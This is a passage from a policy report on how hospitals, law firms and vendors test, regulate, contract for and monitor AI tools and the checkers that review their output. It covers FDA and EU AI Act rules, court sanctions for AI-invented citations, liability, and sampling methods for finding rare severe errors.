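The evidence for checking against sources is stronger, though mostly indirect. Zhu and colleagues found that fact-checks helped where restyled explanations did not. But checking takes effort, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A tool should therefore put the evidence next to the claim. A prescription should appear with the relevant laboratory result and its date, and a citation with the passage of the judgment that supposedly supports the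 argument. To catch omissions, the reviewer also needs a list of what the answer should contain.

A deployer could plant test errors to measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes in daily work. Suppose a hospital has 20 doctors and slips five faulty drafts into each one's queue over a few months. If the doctors catch a third of the 100, the hospital knows their overall recall to within about nine percentage points. It should also count how often they spoil drafts that experts have confirmed as correct. If a doctor approves a planted error, the software must stop it from reaching a patient. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but none of these studies tested that, so for now the reason to do it is measurement.

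No trial has directly tested limits on workload either. The researchers in the patient-message study suspected that tired, overextended doctors welcome any help and review it less carefully, but they didn't vary the workload. Even so, some workloads are clearly too high for careful review. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial took about ten and a half minutes per case when the model went first. At that pace, one doctor could handle about 45 comparable cases in eight hours without a break. If a hospital assigns her 200, it should expect her to read most of them far less thoroughly than the doctors in the trial did.

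## The legal duties of hospitals, law firms and vendors

Most rules on AI in medicine and law rely on a qualified person to review the output before anyone acts on it. None of the main rules in force in December 2026 requires a hospital, law firm or vendor to measure how many severe errors that person or an automatic checker misses. A deployer can therefore obey the law while its checker misses severe errors and nobody notices. Some rules come closer to preventing this, but the most demanding ones for medical AI don't apply until 2027 or later.

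### Medical software that US regulators do not review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The current interpretation of that exemption is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document without binding force. Software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

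1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It is intended to let her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Vendors normally decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. A chat tool that advises doctors from notes and test results might well meet all four conditions. The same tool counts as a device if it advises patients, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against some low-risk software.

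The fourth condition matters most for unverified reasoning. The FDA (2026) recommends that vendors name the intended patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. That description should cover groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies a lot. The output should also identify missing data. In one of the agency's examples, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure alerts the doctor when the record lacks expected information.

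These disclosures would help a careful reader, but they wouldn't necessarily expose the error in the kidney example. Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, a list that doesn't include kidney function. The example is only an illustration, but a tool with those inputs could recommend nitrofurantoin for the 81-year-old woman even though no regulator had reviewed the tool.

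The exemption depends on whether a doctor could review the basis of the advice, and vendors don't have to show that doctors catch errors. The FDA recognizes the problem of automation bias, which it defines to include failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It treats urgent decisions as unsuitable for the exemption because doctors have too little time to check, but the doctors who missed two-thirds of the faulty patient messages were not handling emergencies.

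The FDA's list of exempt software also includes a checker that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. A rule that flags a poor kidney test result when a doctor prescribes nitrofurantoin would probably be exempt too. A hospital can therefore add such a check quickly, but no regulator will ask how many dangerous prescriptions it misses.

### What changed in 2026

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the FDA relaxed its 2022 reading of the third condition to permit such software more explicitly. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

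This makes sense when there is only one reasonable treatment. But a model that has overlooked the patient's kidneys may also be wrong about how many options are reasonable. A list would at least remind the doctor that other drugs exist.

Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device, even though the FDA has changed its guidance on time-critical decisions. The National Law Review reports that the agency removed most of the language under which software for such decisions automatically failed the third condition, but added time pressure to its discussion of the fourth. The FDA deleted another reference to time-critical decisions when it reissued the guidance on 29 January.

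### Planned changes to a regulated device

A vendor whose software is a medical device can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance by submitting a plan for them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device. The vendor can then make those changes without a new application for each, although some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

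Such a plan will catch a silent failure only if it includes tests for one. Suppose a plan lets the vendor replace a checker's model as long as overall recall stays above 90%. Missed safety checks make up 5% of the test errors, and the old model caught 80% of them while the new one catches 20%. If nothing else changes, overall recall falls by only three percentage points, from 95% to 92%, and the update passes. A plan that set a separate minimum recall for missed safety checks would block it.

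These plans exist only for devices. The vendor of an exempt tool can replace the underlying model whenever its contracts allow.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. A medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it generally does for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists certain uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage.

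These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
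| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Deployers' duties follow the same timetable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Until those duties apply, European hospitals have to rely mainly on medical device law and professional duties.

The third row could exempt many tools for years, because the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. If a tool first went on sale in July 2028, a private hospital could buy a copy in 2029 and the high-risk duties would not apply as long as the design stayed the same. How many tools stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the language model behind a tool counts as a significant change.

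Once the duties apply, providers will have to identify foreseeable risks, test the system against measures set in advance, state its accuracy in the instructions, and monitor it after sale. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, with automation bias in mind. A provider that listed missed safety checks as a risk and tested for them separately would probably discover a silent failure. But the Act doesn't require providers to measure recall for each type of severe error, so a provider might try to comply using a single average. The delayed technical standards could settle whether that is enough.

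Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that the provider builds the means of oversight and the deployer supplies the people. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

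A silent failure gives the deployer no such reason. To find one, someone would have to examine outputs that the checker did not flag, but the duty to monitor is based on the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention sampling unflagged outputs, a hospital could follow them exactly and never learn that it has a problem.

The 2026 amendments include one duty that addresses hidden weaknesses more directly. When a hospital turns a general chatbot into an emergency triage tool, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor must then tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one, which it can do in one line of its terms of use. The duty to disclose also covers only known problems, so a vendor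 that has never tested for an error has nothing to disclose.

The overlap between the Act and medical-device law is unsettled. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law and other product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the Act need not apply as well. Separately, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend both device law and the Act's list of product laws. If medical devices moved to the part of the list that now covers machinery, most of the Act's requirements would apply to them only through device law.

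Law firms have much lighter duties under the Act. Its high-risk list covers systems that help courts research and apply the law, but not a firm's drafting tool. A firm must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it does not have to guarantee any particular level, a point explicit in the Act since July 2026.

### US state laws

Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so states have led the way. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted more than 280 bills in the first half of the year, 29 of which became law in 20 states. A law firm's review, reported by PYMNTS, found that nearly every state law distinguishes AI that supports a doctor from AI that replaces one.

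Texas's 2025 law on health records shows how much the wording of a review duty can matter. According to a Texas Legislature summary, an early version required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review AI-created records to ensure that the data were accurate. Legislators amended this, and the enacted law requires review "consistent with medical records standards developed by the Texas Medical Board". Practitioners must also tell patients that they use AI.

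The difference may be small in practice if the board's standards require accurate records. But a doctor can more easily show that she followed a review procedure than that every entry was correct. Goodwin's *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools* (2025) lists penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation. Repeat offenders can also lose their licenses, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

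California law requires AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information to carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them (reproduced in Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). In the patient-message study, some doctors sent faulty replies without editing them. If those doctors had read the replies, a California clinic could have sent them without a disclaimer, and the patients would have had less reason to question the advice.

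Colorado had the state law most likely to make hospitals look for AI failures. It would have required organizations that used high-risk AI to manage its risks and assess its impact, mainly to prevent discrimination. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that drops these requirements. As Manatt Health explains, the new law also exempts FDA-regulated devices and most activities of healthcare providers that federal privacy law covers.

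Rules for therapists are stricter. Colorado and Maine no longer let licensed therapists use AI-generated treatment plans without reviewing them. Texas requires behavior analysts to personally verify that AI-derived information is accurate and evidence-based, and to document this in the client's file. The Texas rule does require checking the content, but a therapist can verify only what a plan contains, and the plan may leave out something essential.

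States have applied the same principle to insurers. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws this year to stop insurers from letting an algorithm make the final decision to refuse payment for care. According to Seugling, Medicare's November guidance on annual wellness visits similarly allows AI to reconcile medication lists and draft a prevention plan, provided that the clinician reviews each one.

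### The position in the UK

The UK has not adopted an equivalent of the AI Act. Software with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These let vendors declare for themselves that much decision-support software complies, so a good deal depends on the vendor's own testing.

The health service's clinical safety standards are more useful for this purpose. In England, DCB0160 requires an organization that introduces health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case. A companion standard, DCB0129, puts similar duties on the manufacturer. A safety officer who listed "the checker passes a drug that is unsafe for the patient's kidneys" as a hazard would have to record how the hospital controls it, which would be a good time to ask for test results. But the standards don't specify how many planted faults a test should use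 or how many misses are too many, and a hazard that nobody thinks of won't be in the log.

### What lawyers must verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies existing professional rules to generative AI. It is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the association's model rules. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. Partners and supervisors must set clear policies and train their staff.

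For court filings, the opinion covers nearly the whole range of legal errors. It advises lawyers to review all AI output for accuracy and to correct misstatements, misleading arguments and failures to include controlling authority. A lawyer following this advice fully would have to read the judgments to catch the miscited case and do a separate search to catch a missing adverse decision.

For other work, the opinion allows lawyers to rely on earlier testing. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts may not have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. This is sensible, but the opinion doesn't specify how many summaries to check. If she checks 30 and finds no mistakes, nearly 10% of the rest could still be faulty. In a set of 1,000 contracts, that would be almost 100 faulty summaries, any of which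 might omit an important clause.

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already applies to AI-drafted filings, with no exception for software. By signing a filing, a lawyer certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal contentions are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it.

Individual courts have added their own requirements, which vary widely. Some federal judges require lawyers to disclose AI use or certify that they have checked its output. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate for all its appeals but dropped it in 2024, and the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in effect since January 2025, does not require disclosure. A certificate may remind a hurried lawyer to look up her citations, but the court cannot tell from it what errors her check would miss.

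The leading English judgment is *Ayinde*, in which the High Court decided two cases together in June 2025. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, as must anyone who relies on another person's AI research. It referred the lawyers to their regulators.

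In *Ayinde*, the court also said that guidance alone was insufficient and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical and effective measures. It warned that future hearings would examine whether they had done so. A firm could respond well by showing how many planted errors its review catches, but the court did not ask for such figures, and such a hearing usually happens only after someone has noticed a bad citation.

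### How courts divide responsibility

American courts have mostly held individual lawyers responsible, but they don't treat in the same way everyone who signs or handles a filing. In a federal case in Delaware, three lawyers breached professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The magistrate judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the state who works with an out-of-state team. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

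The decision is lenient to local counsel, although he was still in breach. A late draft is also an easily foreseeable reason for a check to fail. If local counsel routinely receive filings an hour before the deadline, their signatures provide little protection, whatever the rules require.

Courts can remove a lawyer from a case for repeated errors. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after his three filings had contained fictitious or inaccurate citations and holdings. The judge also ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

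Delegating the check doesn't remove the duty either. In *Leiske*, a case about advance legal fees, the court penalized the lawyer who had delegated the check, but not his firm.

When a judge imposes sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer's firm shares responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, a court-appointed special master used a wider set of powers to order two law firms to pay about $31,000. One firm had used AI to prepare an outline, and the other had put its contents into a brief without checking them. The special master did not penalize the individual lawyers.

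The *Lacey* approach seems more likely to improve checking. Fining one lawyer gives her a strong reason to be careful, but only the firm can buy a better database, give reviewers more time or test the checker. But all these orders concern errors that someone found in a filing, so they give a firm little reason to look for omissions, which opposing counsel may never notice.

### AI output as evidence

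Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers machine-generated output, such as a program's analysis of a medical record, as evidence without an expert witness to explain it. The judge could admit the output only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

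The rule is not in force. The public comment period ended in February 2026. Several judicial bodies and the Supreme Court must then approve the rule, after which Congress has a period in which to block it. Under the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

If adopted, the rule would let an opponent challenge a tool's reliability on the task at hand, which a good average score doesn't establish. A judge might reasonably ask how often the tool misses the finding in dispute. But the rule would not cover briefs, because legal argument is not evidence, and it would not affect the use of AI in hospitals.

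### When a patient sues

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused her injury. AI advice does not set the standard. Whether following or ignoring it creates liability therefore depends on how the advice compares with what a competent doctor would have done:

| AI advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor ignores it |
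|---|---|---|
| Matches accepted care | Little risk | Likely liability if the patient is harmed |
| Falls short of accepted care | Likely liability if the patient is harmed | Little risk |
| Better than accepted care | Some risk if the patient is harmed anyway | Little risk until accepted care catches up |

A silent failure puts the doctor in the middle row. If she prescribes nitrofurantoin to the woman with failing kidneys, an expert witness will probably say that a competent doctor would have checked the kidney result. The lack of a flag from the hospital's checker won't help the doctor much. Malpractice law can therefore identify the error only after the patient is injured and decides to sue.

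The hospital may also be liable, both for its employees' negligence and, in many US states, for its own failure to keep its systems safe. This gives hospitals a reason not to test their checkers, because a hospital that finds its checker catches only 10% of missed safety checks, and keeps relying on it, has produced evidence against itself. A court might well consider the lack of testing negligent, but the patient's lawyer would have to prove negligence without those figures.

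The patient could also sue the vendor under product-liability law for a defective design or an inadequate warning. In the United States, it is uncertain whether a language model is a product, because courts have often treated software as a service or as information. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims about a chatbot app proceed. Vendors can also argue that they warned the doctor and that her decision was the real cause of the injury. But a vendor that relies on the FDA exemption gives up a defense, because the FDA's fullest form of approval blocks many state-law claims.

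State legislators have proposed shifting this balance in both directions. Manatt Health describes one bill that would extend malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI. Another would stop AI companies from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the output. Legislators introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in the first half of 2026, but none had passed by midyear.

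European law will soon become more favorable to patients. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A vendor can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

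### When a client sues, and what a contract can shift

The European directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it will not help a client who loses a case because of faulty AI research. She would usually sue the law firm instead. In a US malpractice claim over how a lawsuit was handled, she generally has to prove that she would have done better without the error. That may be easy if the firm missed a deadline in a strong case, but it is much harder if the firm overlooked an argument that a judge might have rejected anyway. By contrast, a judge can impose sanctions for an invented citation even if it harmed nobody.

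A law firm or hospital that pays compensation may try to recover the money from the vendor, but its contract may limit how much it can recover. Software contracts commonly state that outputs may be wrong, make the customer responsible for checking them, and cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid. If a hospital has paid $50,000 for a tool and owes an injured patient $2 million, it could recover at most $50,000 from the vendor under such a cap.

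The patient did not sign that contract, so its disclaimers don't normally bind her, but she still has to establish her own claim against the vendor. In the UK, a business can't exclude its liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

A law firm can rarely disclaim accuracy to its clients the way a vendor can disclaim it to the firm. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer can't limit her malpractice liability to a client in advance unless the client has independent legal advice.

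### Whether professional duty is enough

Supporters of the present approach argue that doctors and lawyers know the patient or the case and already have strong reasons to check AI output, since they can lose money or their licenses. New rules take time and may be obsolete before they apply. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems after finding that compliance was a heavier burden than expected. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) note in *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* that the US FDA presented its new guidance as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

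Delay can also harm patients. If a rule had kept the AI tool out of the Nairobi clinics for a year while its vendor completed paperwork, patients would have suffered errors that the tool could have prevented.

The main objection is that professional duty puts the burden on the person least able to detect the error. Suppose a doctor uses a tool 1,000 times a year and 1% of its recommendations contain a severe omission. She will see about ten faulty ones, which look like the rest, and she can't tell from them whether the tool has a systematic weakness. A vendor with millions of users could find out by planting a few hundred faults, and the results would help every customer. If 1,000 hospitals each spent 100 hours confirming test cases, they would use 100,000 hours of expert time, much of it on the same questions.

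The case for relying on professionals is strongest when the reviewer can find the evidence quickly. A lawyer can open a cited judgment, so it is reasonable to punish her if she doesn't. The case is much weaker for omissions, which reviewers often miss even when they read carefully. A narrow rule could require vendors to publish recall for each severe type of error and the false-alarm rate. The rule would not require approval before sale, so it should delay useful tools much less than a full regulatory review. It would add to vendors' costs. Vendors might also choose easy test cases, so hospitals and law firms would still need to test the tools on their own work.

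Professional duties also apply only when a professional is involved. In a Utah pilot program, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the program's immediate suspension and, according to Manatt Health, complained that nobody had consulted the board before the launch. If no doctor reviews a renewal, the patient's safety depends on the system's own checks and on whoever has tested them.

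## Buying, monitoring and withdrawing a tool

The law largely leaves hospitals and law firms to find out how many severe errors a checker misses. The best time to ask is before signing a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

### What to ask the vendor

A single accuracy figure says almost nothing about a checker. If 1% of a tool's recommendations are faulty, a checker that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. One with 85% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate is right about 97% of the time, so a buyer who compared accuracy would choose the checker that does nothing. These questions are harder to answer with a flattering average:

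| Question | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|
| What share of each type of severe error does the checker catch, and how many of each did you test? | A good average that comes from easy errors |
| What share of correct outputs does it flag at the same threshold? | High recall that comes from flagging nearly everything |
| On what kind of work did you tune it? | A threshold that suits exam questions or tidy notes |
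| Does it see the patient's record or the cited judgment, or only the answer? | Errors that it has no means of detecting |
| What do its instructions tell it to ignore? | Omissions that it passes on purpose |
| Who built the test set, and did anyone use it to improve the checker? | Easy cases, or cases that shaped the checker |

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judge models, recommends that developers also report the model, the prompt and the judge's common errors.

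The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organizations and companies, published the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), which contains a long list of questions for vendors and sample contract clauses. In one clause, the vendor guarantees a minimum accuracy, and the parties fill in the percentage and the method of measurement. A hospital could replace this with a minimum recall for missed safety checks and a maximum false-alarm rate, both measured on cases the hospital has chosen. A vendor might refuse these terms, and the hospital could consider that refusal when deciding whether to buy the tool.

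The council's sample liability clause also needs a change. The council advises against inappropriately capping damages for patient harm, but the clause's exceptions to the cap cover things such as data breaches and gross negligence, not ordinary errors that injure patients.

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to ask whether the vendor will validate the tool on a sample that represents the place where it will be used. This may be the most useful request, because the results don't depend on how the vendor chose its own test cases.

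### Who tests what

The developer of a language model can test its general abilities, but often doesn't know which products will use it. The vendor knows the product and can run one test with planted faults for all its customers. Only the deployer can check how the product works with its own patients or clients, records and staff. Some testing goes undone when each relies on the others to do it. The developer expects the vendor to test medical use, the vendor's contract makes the customer responsible for checking outputs, and the hospital assumes someone must have tested a product that thousands of clinics already use.

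Official approval isn't proof that a tool has been tested. According to IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026), Ontario's Auditor General examined 20 AI scribes approved for use by the province's doctors. All 20 produced inaccuracies, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed important mental-health details. These counts don't show how often each scribe makes such errors.

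Neither hospitals nor vendors can assume that the other is monitoring a tool after release. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift, a gradual change in a tool's inputs or performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

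In 2026, after the joint guidance, CHAI released playbooks on eight subjects, including the management of outside vendors, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first certification of a health network. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, a law firm's briefing, suggests that a certificate may be useful evidence in litigation. But Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the program assesses how a hospital governs AI and does not validate individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still have a checker that fails to detect most omitted safety checks.

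The simplest remedy is to attach a list of tests to the contract and name the person or company responsible for each. The council's guide makes the hospital's own staff responsible for validating a tool before it goes live. IHI, a US institute for healthcare improvement, describes organizations that assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist together.

### Before and at release

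At release, a tool should do only the tasks on which someone has measured how well the checker works, because results for one task often don't hold for a similar one. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials at Stanford that connected language models to patient records. Two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one-eighth of the summaries for nurses at the end of a shift. That gap is large enough to take seriously, even though both trials were small, with 29 patients in the clinic and six nurses as evaluators.

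The safest first test on live work is to run the tool in the background. It processes real cases as they arrive, while staff work as usual without seeing its output. Reviewers then compare its output with the staff's work. A law firm can run a citation checker this way on briefs that its lawyers already check by hand. The comparison shows what the checker misses, but not how staff will behave once they see its flags. A trial with a small group of users can test that next. Stanford gave ChatEHR, its chat tool for patient records, to 15 people and then 150 before its executives approved a release to about 7,000.

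How much testing a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. The council sorts tools into four levels and puts decision support at the second-lowest if clinicians make the final decision. It assumes that validation processes catch the errors. That assumption looks weak, since doctors in the patient-message study missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. A hospital should choose the level based on what would happen to the patient if the reviewer missed the error too.

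The deployer should also decide before release what would make it stop using the tool, because afterwards staff will depend on it and someone will have a budget to defend. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford that specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they must do.

A checklist with a total score is a poor way to set these conditions. Eniolade scored his five kidney-disease models on eight criteria, worth up to two points each. Every model got 2 points for public code, which earned full marks automatically. Four models got another 2 for giving most patients a single answer, although those answers were mostly wrong, and so scored 4 out of 16. The XGBoost model scored only 2, even though its empty sets were the clearest warning that something had failed. A tool should have to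 meet a minimum recall on the gravest errors, whatever its other scores.

### Reviewing outputs that the checker passed

Reviewing the outputs a checker flags can show how many false alarms it raises, but finding its misses requires reviewing unflagged outputs. One Stanford program is used to identify patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and 81% of clinicians' feedback on it is positive. That feedback is about patients the program flagged, so it would be the same if the program missed half the suitable patients.

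Stanford's experience with ChatEHR shows how much user feedback can miss. About 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. Shah and colleagues took a 10% sample of sessions, which contained 719 summaries, and checked each claim against the patient's record. They found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, though many may have been trivial and half the summaries had one or none. Because they checked only claims that appeared in the summaries, they didn't count omissions.

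Rare errors require a much larger sample. If a severe error occurs once in every 1,000 unflagged outputs, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ randomly chosen outputs is $1-0.999^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

If a severe error occurs once in 1,000 outputs, reviewing 1,000 outputs gives only a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance requires 2,995 reviews, which take about 250 hours at five minutes each, if reviewers recognize every severe error they see. If they catch only a third, they need to review about 9,000 outputs. Even then, the sample can show that the error exists but gives only a rough estimate of its rate. A hospital that found three severe errors in 2,995 outputs would know only that the true rate was probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per 1,000.

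Published trials are often much smaller. Stanford University (2026) reports doctors' feedback on 100 hospital discharge summaries from another AI tool. The doctors noted omissions in 25% of the summaries and reported no severe harm. According to TechTarget, the tool had produced 1,274 summaries in ten weeks. Even if the 100 were a random sample, up to 3% of all the summaries, or about 38, could have been capable of causing severe harm.

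Reviewers can find severe errors with fewer reviews if they sample where those errors are most likely. Suppose all the severe errors concern a few drugs whose safe use depends on kidney function, and these drugs make up 2% of the recommendations. An overall severe error rate of 0.1% would then mean a rate of 5% among those recommendations, so reviewing 59 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error. Normand and colleagues chose some of their patients in a similar way, drawing 100 from the 8,326 patients in their 200,000-patient test set who met an indicator of unsafe prescribing. But such a sample can find only the kinds of error that someone thought to look for.

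A second checker can also help reviewers choose which outputs to check. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from European heart guidelines. Claims that the system accepted but a judge model rejected were wrong more than 12 times as often as randomly chosen claims. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of a tool's unflagged outputs, and these are 12 times as likely as average to contain a severe error. Reviewing 249 of them would then give a 95% chance of finding a severe error, and the whole rejected group would contain 60% of the severe errors. The other 40%, many of them probably omissions, would be in outputs the judge did not reject, so some reviews should still be random.

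Deployers can also use the reviews to decide when to withdraw a tool. A hospital might tolerate one severe error per 1,000 unflagged outputs and review 1,000 each quarter. If it withdrew the tool after a single error, it would withdraw an acceptable tool 63% of the time. If it waited for four errors, it would do so only 2% of the time, but it would miss a fivefold rise in the error rate about a quarter of the time. A sensible compromise is to investigate every severe error, pause the tool for that type of case, and withdraw it entirely at four.

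Some signals are easier to collect because nobody has to know the right answer, but they can be ambiguous. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a test at two British hospital trusts, using chest X-ray tools from two vendors. It tracked the images, the tools' outputs, and how often people and the software agreed. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The software might have been more accurate on the later images, or staff might have begun to defer to it. Either would look like an improvement on a dashboard that showed only agreement.

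There is still little direct evidence on how well hospitals monitor AI in live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that the strongest studies were few and came mostly from rich countries and from technically advanced services such as radiology. The Mayo Clinic, for example, has released 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice and recently increased its monitoring of them, according to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026). Experience with such algorithms may not carry over to a tool that writes treatment plans.

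### When the vendor changes the model

A new model can immediately invalidate a calibration, so the contract has to give the deployer time to recalibrate. Under the council's sample clause, the vendor gives 30 days' notice of an update and installs it in a test environment first. The deployer can delay or reject an update that fails its tests, and the vendor must help restore the old version if performance drops. Another clause requires the vendor to retest the model after every update and at least once a year.

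These clauses are useful only if the tests cover each type of severe error. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system may remain accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or for one group of patients. Even with a right to reject updates, the deployer may lose the old version if the vendor rents its language model from another company and that company retires it. The contract should therefore let the deployer switch off the affected function without paying for it.

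For each of its automated tasks, Stanford keeps a test set with clinician-confirmed answers and reruns it whenever a developer updates or retires the underlying model. Staff also periodically re-extract some of the same patients' records and compare them with the originals. This can reveal changes unrelated to the model. For instance, if a software update stopped laboratory results from reaching the tool, the unchanged model would no longer receive the kidney result.

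### Recording incidents and withdrawing the tool

When someone finds a severe error, the deployer needs to know which other outputs might contain it, because switching off the tool leaves the errors already in its files. To find them, it needs a log of each output, the checker's verdict, the model version and the evidence the checker was given. With that log, a hospital that discovers its checker has been passing nitrofurantoin for patients with failing kidneys can find and contact those who received it. A law firm that discovers a fault in its checker can find the pending cases in which it relied on that checker and correct the briefs before a judge rules.

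Withdrawal also requires another way to do the work. If a clinic has stopped training staff to review prescriptions by hand, its managers will hesitate to withdraw even a dangerous tool. Working without the tool for one day each quarter would show whether the clinic can still manage.

Other deployers could learn from these incidents. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to record AI errors and near misses in their ordinary incident-reporting systems. They also suggest sending reports without identifying details to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects them confidentially. If the tool is a medical device, the hospital can also report to the FDA. The guidance also mentions a planned CHAI registry.

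The voluntary channels receive only what someone has noticed and chosen to report. A doctor who notices that a note omits an allergy may record it as an ordinary documentation error, without knowing that an AI scribe wrote the note. Incident forms should therefore have a field for the AI tools involved. Charlotin's database, the best-known public record of AI errors in legal work, includes only those that reached a court decision. Law firms could share more errors by leaving out the client's details. For example, a firm could report that a tool often cites rulings on notice to support rules about rent.

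The council's sample confidentiality clause might prevent a hospital from warning others that a checker had failed its tests. The clause covers performance benchmarks, and the council's advice on it also mentions test results. The contract protects reports that the law requires, but not voluntary ones. A hospital that uses the clause should add an exception for safety findings before it signs.

### Small clinics and sole practitioners

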